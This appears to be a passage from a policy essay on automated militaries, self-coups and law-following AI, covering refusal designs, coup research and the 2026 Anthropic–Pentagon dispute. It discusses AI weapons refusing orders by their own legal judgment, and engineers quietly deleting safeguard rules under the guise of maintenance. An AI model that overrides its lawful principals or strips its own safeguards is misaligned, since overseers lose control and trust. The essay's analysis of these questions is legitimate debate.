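Automated forces would depend on people in new ways. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, points out that machines that replace some workers usually create a need for others. Cars replaced horse-drawn carriages but required roads, repair shops and gas stations. AI similarly needs plenty of data and practice, as well as stable rules. Businesses can often provide these, but war is rare, confusing and lawless.

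His main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project of the 1980s to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its software. He argued that nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use, and that its designers would have to guess what enemy weapons would look like. Other military software became reliable because people fixed it in the field, but a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Programmers had flown to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

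If Lindsay is right, a president with an automated army would still need technicians, network operators and data specialists, any of whom might refuse. But their refusal would be a weak check on a self-coup. A technician who charges a drone the day before an illegal order has already helped carry it out. A self-coup can also succeed or fail in hours, and a maintenance strike takes days or weeks to ground a fleet.

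Part of Lindsay's argument suggests that self-coups would be easier to automate than wars. He expects armies to use AI mostly in orderly settings with established institutions. A peaceful capital has mapped streets, reliable networks and no enemy jamming signals, so machines that would fail on a battlefield might be able to keep legislators out of a building.

Lindsay also joked that war "at machine speed" is ten years away and always will be. AI has advanced so quickly since 2023 that this is not very reassuring, but his point about organizations doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

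### Machines that refuse

Designers could instead try to build refusal into the machines. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents (systems that perform computer tasks as competently as human experts) should obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such an agent would refuse to break the law even if doing so would serve the person instructing it. On a Lawfare podcast, O'Keefe contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen," which are perfectly loyal and willing to break the law.

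*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments give AI agents government power only after verifying that they will obey the law, even when told not to. The proposal draws on the law governing people who act for others. An employee who commits a crime for his boss is still responsible for it, which discourages bosses from using employees to break the law. Military law similarly holds soldiers responsible for obeying plainly criminal orders. A machine cannot go to prison, so its designers would have to supply the restraint that fear of punishment gives a person.

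In one respect, machines could refuse orders more readily than soldiers. A captain who thinks an order is probably illegal still risks career and freedom by refusing it. A machine has neither to lose, so its designers could have it refuse any order with an 80% or even a 50% chance of being illegal.

But someone has to choose that threshold and tell the machine what the law is. If the machine used the president's and attorney general's interpretation of the law, as Trump's 2025 executive order requires of troops, it would act on an invented emergency as readily as the most obedient officer. A machine that followed the courts would still need instructions for the hours before a judge ruled. It would also have no better way than a soldier to find out whether a reported rebellion was real.

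The rules on unlawful orders are also hard to apply to AI systems because they concern crimes that people commit. An order to shoot prisoners is illegal because obeying it would be murder, which depends partly on the soldier's intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI systems, and suggests that legislators may have to amend some laws.

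Narrow rules would probably work better than a general instruction to obey the law. For instance, an armed machine could be programmed not to enter the legislature's grounds unless the presiding officer had asked for it. It would not have to determine whether there was a rebellion, and legislators under attack could summon help directly, whereas Congress had to wait for the Pentagon on January 6, 2021. But whoever updates the software could delete the rule, perhaps months in advance and disguised as routine maintenance, so the engineers who control updates would be among the people whose refusal mattered most.

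Military leaders may not want machines that judge whether orders are legal. Davidson and colleagues report that the military AI of 2025 only followed instructions and left human operators responsible for legality. They expect people to distrust AI that makes its own legal judgments, and there is some reason for that distrust. An officer who wrongly refuses a lawful order delays one unit, but a legal error in widely used software could ground an elected government's drones during a war. The engineers who wrote the software's legal rules would also be no more accountable to voters than generals are.

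### What tanks suggest about coups

Automation might also protect elected governments from their generals. A general who wants to overthrow a president needs soldiers who will follow him, and machines that accept orders only through the lawful chain of command would not obey him. But the president is at the top of that chain. In an old democracy, where coups are already very rare, the president would gain more from such machines than voters would.

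Tanks and armored vehicles are the nearest historical comparison. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) measured how heavily the world's armies relied on them, relative to manpower, between 1979 and 2019. More mechanized armies had fewer coups. This is somewhat surprising, since armored vehicles are useful for seizing a capital. Tanks shelled Chile's presidential palace in 1973, and Thai plotters used armored units to occupy key buildings in Bangkok in 2006.

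Choulis and colleagues consider whether new equipment keeps officers content, or whether the training it requires makes them more professional. They put more weight on the danger of a failed plot. If units end up fighting each other, heavy weapons make the fight far more destructive, so officers hesitate to start or join a plot.

The analogy with automation is loose, because officers might fear a clash less if machines did most of the fighting and few of their own soldiers died. The study also counts coups by the military, so it provides no evidence about presidents who use the military to stay in power.

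The study borrows three ways of understanding a coup from the political scientist Naunihal Singh: as a battle, which the stronger side wins; as an election, in which officers support the side they prefer; or as a coordination game, in which each officer joins the side he expects others to join. All three apply to an army with tanks, because the tanks have crews. Automated units would have no crews to choose a side, so a struggle between them would depend on firepower and on who controlled them. That would remove the kinds of hesitation that have stopped both coups and self-coups.

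### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier to the US military, tried to set its own limits on how the military used AI. Its terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that its model, Claude, was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

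At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

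The administration was right about the basic principle that elected leaders should decide how the military fights. A company has even less claim to overrule them than a general, who at least swears an oath to the Constitution. Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help replace Claude if the department wanted another supplier. It behaved more like the Israeli reservists who stopped volunteering in 2023 than like an officer who disobeys. A government can fairly respond to such a supplier by buying elsewhere, but punishing it is much harder to justify.

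The limits would have been a weak defense against a self-coup in any case, because they existed only in a contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A president prepared to close Congress would hardly worry about breaching a supplier's terms. OpenAI's quick deal also suggests that one AI company's refusal, like one infantry company's, stops an order only until the president finds another company to carry it out. The department's own standard, "all lawful uses," has a different weakness, because the administration's lawyers would normally be the first to decide what is lawful.

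Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing the government's views on AI. She found no evidence that the company could sabotage its models, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. According to Huamani, observers expected the government to fight the ruling.

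On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in a separate case about another supply chain law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). One of the three judges dissented. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed several earlier panels that sided with the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

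Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and another judge suggested, in their questions in May, that AI's unpredictability, together with distrust of the supplier, could justify treating a model as a risk. Katsas was concerned that a model might behave in ways the government did not want. A machine built to refuse illegal orders would sometimes behave that way, so a defense secretary could use the same reasoning to exclude it from the military.
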